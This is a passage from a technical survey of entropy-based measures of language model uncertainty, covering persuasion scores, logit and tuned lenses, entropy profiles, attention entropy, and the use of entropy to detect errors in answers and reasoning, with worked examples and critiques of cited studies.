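The same numbers give an attribution score for "dog". The score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability after the actual prompt and its average probability over the candidates, where the average is weighted by the fourth column. Here the ratio is 0.05/0.046 and the score is only 0.13 bits, even though the response is five times as likely after "dog" as after "cat". It is low because "barked" already implies that the animal is a dog. A low score can therefore mean that a word is redundant, rather than that the response doesn't depend on what the word refers to.

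Shilpika and colleagues applied the method to seven prompts and eight small models. Tokens with scores near zero mostly had low contextual entropy, as in the example. In GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, however, many such tokens had high entropy, so the context did not determine them and they did not affect the response. The researchers interpret this as a sign of incomplete training. That is plausible, but they tested only seven prompts, and these older models may spread probability over more tokens in every context.

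One of their prompts described NASA's Cassini probe and ended with the question "When was the Cassini launched?" Llama 3.2 1B Instruct gave a garbled response that began with "1997?". The prompt's final question mark had an attribution score near zero, but the KL divergence between the distributions for it without and with the response was 12.15 (apparently in nats). With the response included, the model gave " in" a higher probability than the question mark, because "launched in 1997?" reads more smoothly than "launched? 1997?".

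The same prompt labelled its text "Passage", which the tokeniser splits into "Pass" and "age". "age" had a negative score, meaning the response was less likely with it than with the average candidate. The model favoured "entence", as in "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", the model answered coherently that the year was 1997. It gave the same answer when they changed only the second piece, making the label "Passentence".

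### Persuasion and susceptibility

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined two scores for experiments that put a whole sentence before a question. If c is the context, q(e) a question about an entity e, and A the answer, the persuasion score of the context is

ψ(c, q(e)) = KL( p(A | c, q(e)) ‖ p(A | q(e)) )

The susceptibility score of the question is the average persuasion score over contexts:

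χ(q(e)) = Σ_c p(c) ψ(c, q(e)) = H(A | q(e)) − H(A | C, q(e))

where C is a context drawn at random. This is the mutual information between context and answer, because Du and colleagues define p(A | q(e)) as the average prediction over contexts.

Suppose a model is asked for a country's capital after a context that names either city A or city B. The two contexts are equally common, and the model puts all its probability on these two cities. The question is asked about Slovenia, where A is Ljubljana, and about a fictional country that the model has learned nothing about.

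| Country | P(A) after context A | P(A) after context B | Average P(A) | Persuasion of A (bits) | Persuasion of B (bits) | Susceptibility (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Fictional | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The fictional country is about six times as susceptible. For Slovenia, the context that confirms the right answer gets the higher persuasion score because the baseline is the average over contexts, and 0.98 is further from 0.84 in KL divergence than 0.70 is. If the baseline is instead the model's prediction without any context, and that prediction gives Ljubljana a probability of 0.95, the persuasion scores become 0.02 for the true context and 0.47 for the false one. Later work often describes the score this way, so anyone comparing results needs to check which baseline each study used.

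Du and colleagues calculated the scores for six Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. They took 122 types of fact from the YAGO database, such as capitals and official languages. For each type they used 50 real entities, 50 invented ones and 600 short contexts, with both open and yes-or-no questions. They used the distribution over the next token instead of over full answers, which can mislead when two answers begin with the same token.

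Contexts that mentioned the entity the question asked about were significantly more persuasive than contexts that mentioned a different one. This held for at least 95% of open questions and 83% of yes-or-no questions in every model. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, susceptibility was significantly lower for real entities than for invented ones on 73 of the 122 open questions and 61 of the yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility also fell as the entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

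The scores were less reliable for yes-or-no questions. For 59% of open questions, contexts that switched the model to the answer they supported had significantly higher persuasion scores than contexts that left its answer unchanged. This was true for only 34% of yes-or-no questions. Adding "definitely" to a context made it more persuasive mainly for yes-or-no questions. Du and colleagues suggest that the model may associate "definitely" with "Yes" and "not" with "No". If so, part of the score reflects word association rather than use of the stated fact.

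Other researchers have adapted the persuasion score. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) replaces KL divergence with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from the old and new predictions to their midpoint, so swapping the two predictions doesn't change the score. *Adaptive Guidance for Retrieval-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) uses KL divergence to measure how far retrieved documents shift the predictions of models that fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right.

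Neither change shows which answer the context favours. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a targeted persuasion score. The researcher chooses a target answer and defines how far each answer is from it. The score is the average distance from the target without the context, weighted by the model's probability for each answer, minus the same average with the context. For film ratings from 0 to 9 with a target of 9, a natural distance is the difference between the rating and 9, divided by 9. A context that raises the model's average rating from 4 to 7 then scores 3/9, or 0.33, and one that lowers it gets a negative score.

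Nguyen and colleagues used this score to test whether the order of film reviews in a prompt matters. They gave Qwen2.5 models nine positive reviews and one negative review, and moved the negative one through all ten positions. The negative review lowered the score most when it came first or last. The ratings the models wrote showed no such pattern, because a shift in probability often left the most likely rating unchanged.

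### Meaning, length and format

If editing the prompt changes a prediction, the output must depend on something in the edited text. But most edits change several things at once. Adding a paragraph adds facts, lengthens the prompt, moves the question later and may introduce a new format.

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, lengthened the prompt without adding evidence by repeating one assertion many times after a question. They proved that the next-token distribution converges to a limit as the number of copies grows, for transformers with a common way of encoding position and no limit on context length. Attention weights sum to one, so once the copies fill most of the context, another copy barely changes the average that each head computes. The limit depends on the question, so enough repetitions make the model give the repeated answer to some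 questions, while no number is enough for others.

An instruction can affect a model's answers more than the information that comes with it. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a system that retrieves passages and puts them in the prompt with an instruction to answer only from them. Given three true but irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. Without passages it was correct 83.7% of the time, but that prompt could not include the instruction. The refusals therefore don't show that irrelevant text made the model unable to recall the answers, since the model may only have been following the instruction.

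Du and colleagues built their relevant and irrelevant contexts from the same sentence templates, so differences in format or length are unlikely to explain why the relevant ones were more persuasive. But the relevant contexts repeated a name from the question, and a model could respond to that repetition without using the meaning of the sentence. Testing a context that repeats the name but states an unrelated fact would help separate the effect of repetition from the effect of meaning.

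Comparing outputs from two prompts doesn't identify the internal mechanism that produced them, even if the prompts are perfectly matched. Changing one early word can alter the activations in every layer, at that position and all later ones. Two networks could also produce identical probabilities for every prompt in an experiment, and therefore the same entropies, persuasion scores and context-length curves, while using different mechanisms. One might copy the answer from the context with an attention head, while the other combines the context with stored facts in its MLPs.

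## Entropy measured layer by layer

Two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways usually have different intermediate activations. One way to compare them is to convert each layer's activations into a next-token distribution and measure its entropy.

### The logit lens

The usual tool for this is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. It takes the residual stream after a layer ℓ and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding, as if the network ended there:

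p_ℓ = softmax(W_U Norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the stream vector at one position and W_U is the unembedding matrix. In GPT-2 Small this gives twelve distributions per position, and the last is the model's actual prediction. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the lens amounts to setting the contributions of all later layers to zero.

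The blog post applies the lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token was "oreceptor" at some layers and the correct "oregressive" at later ones. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. The post warns that activations probably contain information that doesn't show up as scores over tokens.

The same formula works on a single component's output. *TriLens* (2026) computes separate entropies for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output at each layer.

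### Entropy profiles

In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) apply the logit lens after every layer for each token the model generates. The entropies of the resulting distributions, listed by layer, are the token's entropy profile. For a longer response, they join its tokens' profiles into a matrix or average them. Their formula omits the final normalisation, but their code includes it.

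One study compared 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 100 million and 9 billion parameters. In GPT models, entropy started high and fell gradually through the layers. In Llama models, it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell again near the end. Profiles from the same family lined up when plotted against relative depth, which matches the middle layer of a small model with the middle layer of a large one.

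To measure how distinctive the profiles are, Ali and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a profile based on the most similar profiles whose labels are known. The table gives its F1 and AUC scores. F1 combines precision and recall, with a perfect score of 100%. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member, so guessing scores 50%.

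| What the classifier distinguished | Data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | 12 models | F1 of 98% |
| Model size, in four groups | The same 12 models | F1 of 96% |
| Task: continue a story, count its words, or give its main idea or subject | 2,400 prompts for each of six models | AUC of 95–98% |
| Format: poem, scientific piece or chat log | 450 responses from each of two models | AUC of 98–99% |

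Ali and colleagues say that entropy profiles cluster by model family rather than by size, yet the classifier identified size almost as well as family. With only 12 models, it could have identified both by recognising individual models, if profiles from the same model appeared in both the training and test data.

The intermediate layers do add information. In a version of the task experiment with Gemma 2 2B, the AUC was 90% with all layers but 77% with only the last, which is ordinary output entropy. What the extra information is about is less clear. A request to count words produces a number, while a request to continue a story produces prose. Some prompts scrambled the words of the story to control for its wording, but this does not control for differences between the responses. The classifier may therefore be detecting what kind of text the model is writing. (Profiles also predict, less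 accurately, whether an answer is correct.)

### Widening and narrowing the candidates

Ali and colleagues interpret a rise in entropy from one layer to the next as a sign that the layer has added candidates for the next token, and a fall as a sign that it has removed some. They define the candidates as the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability exceeds 0.6. If a layer changes the distribution from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), entropy rises from 0.57 to 1.56 bits and the number of candidates rises from one to two.

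Entropy can change while the number of candidates stays the same. For example, a change from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.61, 0.195, 0.195) raises entropy to 1.35 bits but still leaves one candidate. In practice, the two measures usually moved together, with a rank correlation between their changes of 0.74 to 0.88 in four models. Neighbouring layers also shared many of their candidates, so the sets were not simply being replaced. However, both measures come from the logit lens, so their agreement cannot show that the lens decodes the layers correctly.

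The results so far are correlations from ordinary runs. Ali and colleagues also intervened on six models by setting the contributions of selected layers to zero while the models answered multiple-choice questions. They removed the layers with the largest rises in entropy, those with the largest falls, or random ones. In both Llama models, removing the single layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. In three of the four Gemma models, removing the layers with the largest rises also did more damage than removing those with the largest falls, but the reverse was true in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B.

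This shows that the removed layers mattered for the answers, but not that they mattered because they widened the set of candidates. Llama's entropy rises from a low start, so the layer with the largest rise may be an early one on which all later layers depend. Removing random layers doesn't control for this, because they come from all depths. A better control would remove layers that leave entropy unchanged and sit at similar depths to the original ones.

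In *Probing Information Distribution in Transformer Architectures through Entropy Analysis*, Buonanno, Rivetti and colleagues (2025) compared entropy with prediction error in three sizes of GPT-2, using 4,626 passages of 40 tokens each. The error of the top token fell steadily from layer to layer. Average entropy fell through most of the network but rose again in the last one or two layers of the medium and largest models. The researchers suggest that these last layers let the model consider more alternatives.

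The same pattern would appear if the earlier layers were overconfident and the last layers corrected this, as some last-layer neurons can. The pattern could also have a technical cause, because their formula has no final normalisation. If their code omitted it too, a longer stream vector would give larger logits and therefore lower entropy.

### Uncertainty or a mismatch of coordinates

Training fits the unembedding to the output of the last layer, but earlier layers need not store information in the same form. Suppose a model without normalisation has two tokens, "yes" and "no", and a residual stream of two numbers used directly as their logits. A final vector of (4, 0) gives "yes" a probability of 0.98 and an entropy of 0.13 bits. Suppose an earlier layer holds this vector rotated by 45 degrees, as (2.83, 2.83), and a later layer rotates it back. At the earlier layer, the lens gives each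 token a probability of 0.5, and therefore an entropy of 1 bit, even though the answer is already determined. With a rotation of 90 degrees, the lens would show 0.13 bits and the wrong answer, so low entropy can also be misleading.

*interpreting GPT* raises the same possibility and suggests why it mostly doesn't happen in GPT-2. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates throughout. The lens is less reliable on other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, they averaged the lens's distributions over many positions and compared the result with the average of the model's final predictions. The KL divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of a Pythia model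 with 160 million parameters and one with 12 billion.

High entropy in an early layer may therefore mean that the model is uncertain, that the lens decodes the layer in the wrong coordinates, or both. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes high-entropy readouts in early layers to this mismatch. The differences between model families in *Entropy-Lens* could also come partly from how closely each family's early layers match its unembedding.

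### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is the tuned lens, which learns a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer and applies them before the logit lens:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final prediction to the lens's prediction. In the two-token example, A_ℓ could learn to undo the rotation. In tests, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity and bias than the logit lens. The directions that most affected the lens's output also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output when they were removed from the model's activations.

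*Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the logit lens and the tuned lens on a 12-layer model. After the first layer, the top token was correct 3.0% of the time under the logit lens and 9.0% under the tuned lens. The figures were 10.8% and 19.0% after the seventh layer, and 39.0% for both after the last. The logit lens therefore did not decode some information that was already present in the earlier layers.

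The tuned lens can change what a layer appears to be doing. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied it to Pythia 6.9B and found that the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, compared with about a third of the final ones. They concluded that early layers predict common words. The logit lens does not show this pattern, and a tuned lens would produce it even from a layer that contained nothing useful, because outputting the model's average prediction would minimise its training loss. Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with the most frequent token updated 1,000 times less often, and that token still dominated. This makes a simple training bias less likely, but it doesn't show that the model uses these early predictions.

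Their other experiment is stronger evidence that tuned-lens readouts can track real processing. While the model answered a multiple-choice question, they overwrote the residual stream at one layer with its value from a question about whether a review was positive or negative. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D when they overwrote an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they overwrote a later one. The switch happened at about the layer where the lens first ranked the four letters as the top four tokens.

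According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a lens trained to match the final output may hide intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) instead uses the average effect that a small change at a layer has on the final residual stream, at the same position and later ones. Its readouts are still noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. They also include words the model might write later, so their entropy would not measure uncertainty about the next token alone.

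*LLM Microscope* (2025) computes entropy at every layer with both the logit lens and the tuned lens. Using both lenses is useful because a rise in entropy that appears under only one may come from the lens itself. Even when both agree, high entropy means only that neither lens produced a confident prediction. The layer might still hold the answer in a form that takes further non-linear computation to read.

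### Curvature across tokens

*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) avoids the lens problem by comparing the geometry of intermediate layers with the entropy of the model's actual output. At a given layer, the stream vectors of successive tokens form a path. If x_k is the vector at position k, the step to the next token is v_k = x_{k+1} − x_k, and curvature is the angle between consecutive steps. For example, a path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) has a curvature of zero, while a path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) has a curvature of 90 degrees. The paper's measure averages three recent angles.

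A straight path should be easier to extrapolate, which should make the next token more predictable. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, higher curvature correlated with higher output entropy, most strongly in the middle layers. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, so curvature accounted for about 2% of the variation in entropy.

They then changed the activations directly by adding a vector at one position in a middle layer and recomputing the output. The vector was one-fifth as long as the step to the next token, and they repeated this 300 times per token. Changes in curvature and entropy were reliably correlated only when the added vectors lay along directions in which the path had recently moved. There was no reliable correlation for random directions or for the directions in which activations vary most across the dataset. In late layers of Pythia, the correlation for path-aligned changes became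 negative, but these changes also scrambled the ranking of tokens.

The experiment shows that the path's recent directions affect entropy. It is weaker evidence that curvature itself is the cause, because moving a vector along those directions also changes whatever else they encode.

King and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty on curvature in two middle layers. Among sentences whose curvature had changed as intended, models trained to have straighter paths had slightly lower entropy on all three datasets, and models trained to have more curved paths had higher entropy on two of the three. Loss on held-out text was similar across the models, so those with straighter paths were more confident without predicting the text better. It is still unclear whether their calibration improved.

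### Attention entropy

Some papers also report attention entropy, which measures something different. If a head at the current position gives weight a_j to position j, its attention entropy is

H_att = −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ

Output entropy measures the spread of a distribution over possible next tokens, while attention entropy measures the spread of a distribution over positions in the existing text. Neither determines the other. If a head spreads its attention evenly over eight positions, its attention entropy is 3 bits, but if all eight hold the same value vector, the head passes on that vector exactly and the output entropy can still be near zero. A head that attends to only one position has an attention entropy of zero, but what it copies may support two next tokens equally.

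In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026) measured both in four models answering questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. They averaged attention entropy over heads and layers and compared the first 20% of each response with the last 20%, so the results show changes over the course of a response, not from layer to layer. The values are apparently in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

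| Model | Attention entropy, early to late | Rise | Rise expected from even attention | Output entropy, early to late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.45 to 2.12 | 0.67 | 1.51 | 0.87 to 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.05 to 2.62 | 0.57 | 1.46 | 0.51 to 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 1.77 to 2.05 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.53 to 0.002 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.53 to 2.25 | 0.72 | 1.83 | 0.25 to 0.50 |

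Attention entropy rose in every model, but output entropy fell in two and rose in the other two. Adeseye and colleagues suggest that the models may be gathering context more broadly towards the end of a response. A simpler explanation is that the text gets longer. A head that attends evenly to n positions has an entropy of log n, which grows with every token even if the head's behaviour stays the same.

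The fourth column estimates this effect from the average lengths of the prompts and responses. For Llama, the text is about 82 tokens long at the midpoint of the early part and 370 at the midpoint of the late part, so the entropy of evenly spread attention would rise by ln(370/82) = 1.51 nats. In all four models, the actual rise was 38% to 44% of the model's estimate, although average response lengths ranged from 26 to 431 tokens. This steady proportion suggests that much of the rise comes from text length. Comparing attention at matched text lengths would test this.

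## Tests of entropy against correct answers

A model can have low output entropy and still be wrong. Researchers measure how often this happens by asking a model questions with known answers, marking each response as right or wrong, and comparing the entropies of the two groups.

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, called AUC in the experiments on entropy profiles. Here it is the chance that a random wrong answer has higher entropy than a random right one. If two right answers have entropies of 0.2 and 0.5 bits, and three wrong answers have 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1 bits, the wrong answer has the higher entropy in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the entropies, so doubling them all doesn't change it. A good AUROC therefore doesn't mean that a threshold chosen for one model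 will work for another.

### Entropy as an error detector

In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on eight question sets covering trivia, reading comprehension, biomedicine and school mathematics. They collected 500 responses for each of the 80 combinations of model and question set, and GPT-4.1-nano marked them. The median error rate was 27%.

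The Calibrated Entropy Score uses the average and maximum entropy of the tokens in a response. It converts each into a percentile of a reference set of token entropies and takes the geometric mean of the two. If the average is higher than 80% of the reference entropies and the maximum is higher than 98%, the score is √(0.80 × 0.98) = 0.89. The reference entropies can come from correct responses only, or from all responses without marking them.

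The table compares the unmarked version with two older scores on two of the models. It gives the range of AUROCs across the eight question sets, with the average in brackets.

| Score | Responses needed per question | Llama 3 8B Instruct | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated Entropy Score | One | 0.57–0.79 (0.66) | 0.62–0.74 (0.68) |
| Length-normalised entropy | One | 0.57–0.78 (0.66) | 0.60–0.75 (0.67) |
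| Semantic entropy | Several | 0.53–0.77 (0.64) | 0.53–0.65 (0.58) |

All the averages are above 0.5, so these scores carry some information about errors, but the new score is barely better than length-normalised entropy. Length-normalised entropy had the same AUROC as perplexity on every set of questions, which suggests that it was actually the average surprisal of the generated tokens. Villani and colleagues also compared 44 ways of summarising the entropies and found that theirs had the best average rank. They used the same responses to build the reference set and to calculate the AUROCs, so such a small advantage may not carry over to new data.

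An AUROC of 0.70 is modest in practice. If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of the wrong answers also flags 54% of the correct ones. At an error rate of 27%, almost two-thirds of the flagged answers would be correct.

Villani and colleagues also compared the token entropies of right and wrong responses directly. The two distributions differed significantly in 72 of the 80 combinations, but the largest gap between their cumulative curves had a median of only 10 percentage points. The shapes still differed in all 80 after the researchers removed the difference in averages. They also prove that the score's chance of detecting an error approaches one as responses get longer, assuming that token entropies are independent and that errors raise them. A confident error violates the second assumption. Responses of fewer than ten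 tokens also provide little data for the test.

Results from different papers are hard to compare because researchers mark answers in different ways. Some require an exact match with the reference answer, while others accept any answer with the same meaning, according to the survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026). Many papers do not state which rule they use.

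### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 as a way to stop differences in wording from counting as uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues presented it as a detector of false statements in *Nature* in 2024. The method has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Use a language model to compare the answers in pairs, and group two answers together if each entails the other.
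3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. A simpler version counts the answers instead.
4. Calculate the entropy of the resulting distribution over groups.

Suppose six of ten answers give a price of 10 cents, some as "10 cents" and others as "$0.10", three give 5 cents and one gives a dollar. Grouped by meaning, the answers have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. If all ten answers gave 10 cents, the entropy would be zero, whether or not that was the true price.

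In the original experiments, semantic entropy detected errors better than earlier measures on two sets of questions, using OPT models. Later results are mixed. In Villani and colleagues' comparison, it scored below the single-response measures on average for both models in the table. Their own score beat it in 72% of the 80 combinations, but the difference in rank across all 80 was not statistically significant.

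### Confident errors

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B a set of 784 factual questions, many about obscure facts or events after the end of its training data. The model answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and gave wrong answers to 402. Kazei measured confidence as the average log probability of the generated tokens, which is the average surprisal with the sign reversed. It was −0.10 for correct answers and −0.15 for wrong ones, or typical token probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.86. The two groups overlapped so heavily that Kazei judged the measure unusable as a predictor. In the five most confident wrong answers, the typical token probability was about 0.95.

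The small model marked its own answers, which may have introduced errors, though a second model with web search substantially agreed with its marking. Larger models may also give better results.

Confident errors also occur when the model has the knowledge to answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples in which a model answered one prompt correctly but gave a false answer to another with high probability and low semantic entropy. *HACK* (2025) estimated that, when models had the knowledge to answer correctly, between 9% and 43% of their false answers were highly certain, depending on the model, the prompt and which of three certainty measures the researchers used. Correct answers were more certain overall, but many had low certainty.

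A single misreading can make every sampled answer wrong in the same way. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) gives the example "What is a third divided by a half?" The model took "a third" to mean 3 and answered 6 instead of two-thirds. Its other samples used the same reading, so the semantic entropy was 0.0. The paper also found that some apparent confident errors were marking mistakes. In one case the reference answer was wrong, and in another the marking model marked a correct answer wrong. Published rates of confident error may therefore be somewhat too high.

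*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most of these methods measure whether a model's answers agree with one another, not whether they are true. This is a fair description of semantic entropy, which never compares an answer with anything outside the model. The measure is still useful, because models often give inconsistent answers when they lack knowledge. Collecting more samples cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time, but its internal activations might. Liang and colleagues give an illustrative case in which a model with 0.5 billion parameters gave the same wrong answer across samples while its internal state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

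### Questions with several answers or none

Most tests use questions with one right answer. *Why Don't You Know?* compared 16 uncertainty measures on 539 questions, each written in three versions. The first version has one right answer. The second has several and accepts any of them, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out information, so the right response is to ask for clarification.

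The paper scores the measures with a prediction rejection ratio, which is based on how much the quality of the remaining answers improves when a program declines to answer the most uncertain questions first. The ratio is 0 for random rejection and 1 for a perfect ordering. The table gives averages over five models.

| Measure | One answer | Several valid answers | One-answer and unclear questions mixed | All three types |
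|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Every measure got worse on average, though a few improved slightly for particular models. When a question has several valid answers, like the one about desert animals, correct responses look uncertain. Unclear questions should produce high uncertainty, but the models almost never asked for clarification and instead chose one interpretation and answered it confidently. Raising the entropy threshold to accept more of the correct responses would also let through more answers to unclear questions.

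Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, report a larger drop. They built two datasets that include the true distribution of answers to each ambiguous question and found that existing measures did little better than chance. Based on a theoretical analysis, they attribute the earlier good results to test questions with no real ambiguity.

Grouping answers by meaning doesn't solve this problem, because the valid answers have different meanings. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that on ambiguous datasets, the probability of the model's most likely answer often predicted errors better than semantic entropy did. In one example, an error predictor trained on semantic entropy put the chance of a wrong answer to an ambiguous question at 73.8% because the model's answers varied.

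Games of chance allow a different kind of test because the correct entropy is known. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts, such as "Flip a coin", and asked for only the result. They sampled five responses to each prompt and five more to a version of it that specified a fair or random choice. All entropies below are in bits.

| Prompt | Entropy of a uniform choice | GPT-4.1, plain prompt | GPT-4.1, fair or random | DeepSeek, plain prompt | DeepSeek, fair or random |
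|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 1.00 | 0.0002 | 0.008 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Roll a die | 2.58 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 1.24 | 1.16 |
| Pick a playing card | 5.70 | 2.44 | 3.49 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 5.29 | 0.89 | 2.98 | 0.14 | 1.1 |

Every response was valid, but both models answered "heads" to every coin prompt and "4" to every die prompt. In follow-up conversations, the models could state the correct probabilities. Low entropy on the coin prompt correctly reflects how predictable the model's answer is, but it doesn't measure the uncertainty of a coin toss. Someone who uses a model's token probabilities to forecast a real event can likewise mistake the probability of an answer for the probability of the event.

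### Entropy during reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some programs stop the reasoning early once entropy has fallen. That makes sense only if the model is becoming more likely to give the right answer, not just more certain. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) sets out when falling entropy should go with a greater chance of a correct answer.

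The entropy in their definition is that of the final answer, given the question and the reasoning so far. They estimate it by stopping at several points, letting the model finish many times from each point, and counting the answers. For reasoning step k, they define two quantities:

δₖ = (answer entropy before the step) − (answer entropy after it)

Δₖ = log [ p(valid answers after the step) / p(valid answers before it) ]

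The assumption is that steps which reduce entropy also make valid answers more likely on average:

E[Δₖ | δₖ > 0] ≥ εₖ > 0

A single step can still lower the entropy while making the right answer less likely. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and before some step the model would answer 12, 15 or 18 with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The step contains an arithmetic mistake and changes these to 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The entropy falls from 1.57 to 0.57 bits, so δ is 1.00. But the right answer is now one-eighth as likely, so Δ is −3 bits. The assumption fails if such steps are common enough to outweigh the helpful ones.

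Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues argue that training on ordinary text doesn't guarantee the assumption. From that text, a model learns how reasoning relates to the answers that follow, whether or not those answers are right. Fine-tuning on correct solutions, or reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, should teach the model to relate reasoning to the right ones. They expect the assumption to fail in models without such training, on unfamiliar or adversarial problems, and on problems too hard for the model.

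The study covered sixteen models and four sets of problems. For each piece of reasoning, it calculated the correlation between answer entropy and the surprisal of the right answer. A positive correlation means the right answer became more likely as entropy fell. The table shows results for four pairs of models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on algebra problems from the harder MATH set.

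| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, instruction-tuned | MATH, base | MATH, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

Instruction tuning raised the correlation in all of these pairs, and a separate fine-tuning experiment produced the same effect. The Qwen base models already had high correlations on GSM8K, perhaps because their training data included many worked solutions.

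These correlations partly measure accuracy and don't test the assumption directly. The correlation tends to be positive when the reasoning settles on the right answer and negative when it settles on a wrong one, so a model that is right more often will usually have a higher average correlation. Comparing models with similar accuracy would help control for this.

Two results on MATH are harder to explain. A DeepSeek-R1 model trained for reasoning had a correlation of −0.77, and a Qwen model specialised in mathematics had −0.54. The paper attributes poor results on MATH to problems beyond the models' abilities, which is a surprising explanation for models built for this kind of task. The measurement may have contributed, because the researchers limited the length of each response and put all responses without a readable answer into one category. If long reasoning often reached the limit, many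 responses would have been cut off before giving an answer and counted as agreeing on the same wrong one.

### Entropy calibration

When a model writes a long text, it also has to cope with its own earlier choices. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated if

average of −log p(text the model writes) = average of −log p(text people write)

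where p is the model's probability for the whole text. The left side is the entropy of the model's own output and the right side is its log loss, the total surprisal of human text. The comparison by Scheibner and colleagues used human text for both quantities, so a model could pass their test and fail this one. Text with too much entropy tends to be incoherent, and text with too little tends to be repetitive.

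The two sides diverge because models are trained to continue human text but have to continue their own output when they generate. Sampling eventually picks an unlikely token that was rare in the training data. This token becomes part of the context and makes the next predictions less certain, which makes sampling more likely to pick other unusual tokens.

Suppose each token has a 1% chance of permanently derailing the text, and that derailing raises the entropy from 3 bits per token to 6. After 100 tokens, 63% of texts have derailed and the average entropy is 4.9 bits per token. The same model's log loss on human text would stay near 3 bits per token, because no derailing token enters the context.

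Cao and colleagues used a similar toy model to predict whether more training data would help. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing a token that appeared only once among m training tokens scales as m^(1/α − 1). For ordinary text α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely helps, because new rare tokens keep appearing as the dataset grows. For code α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, so the chance falls as the dataset grows.

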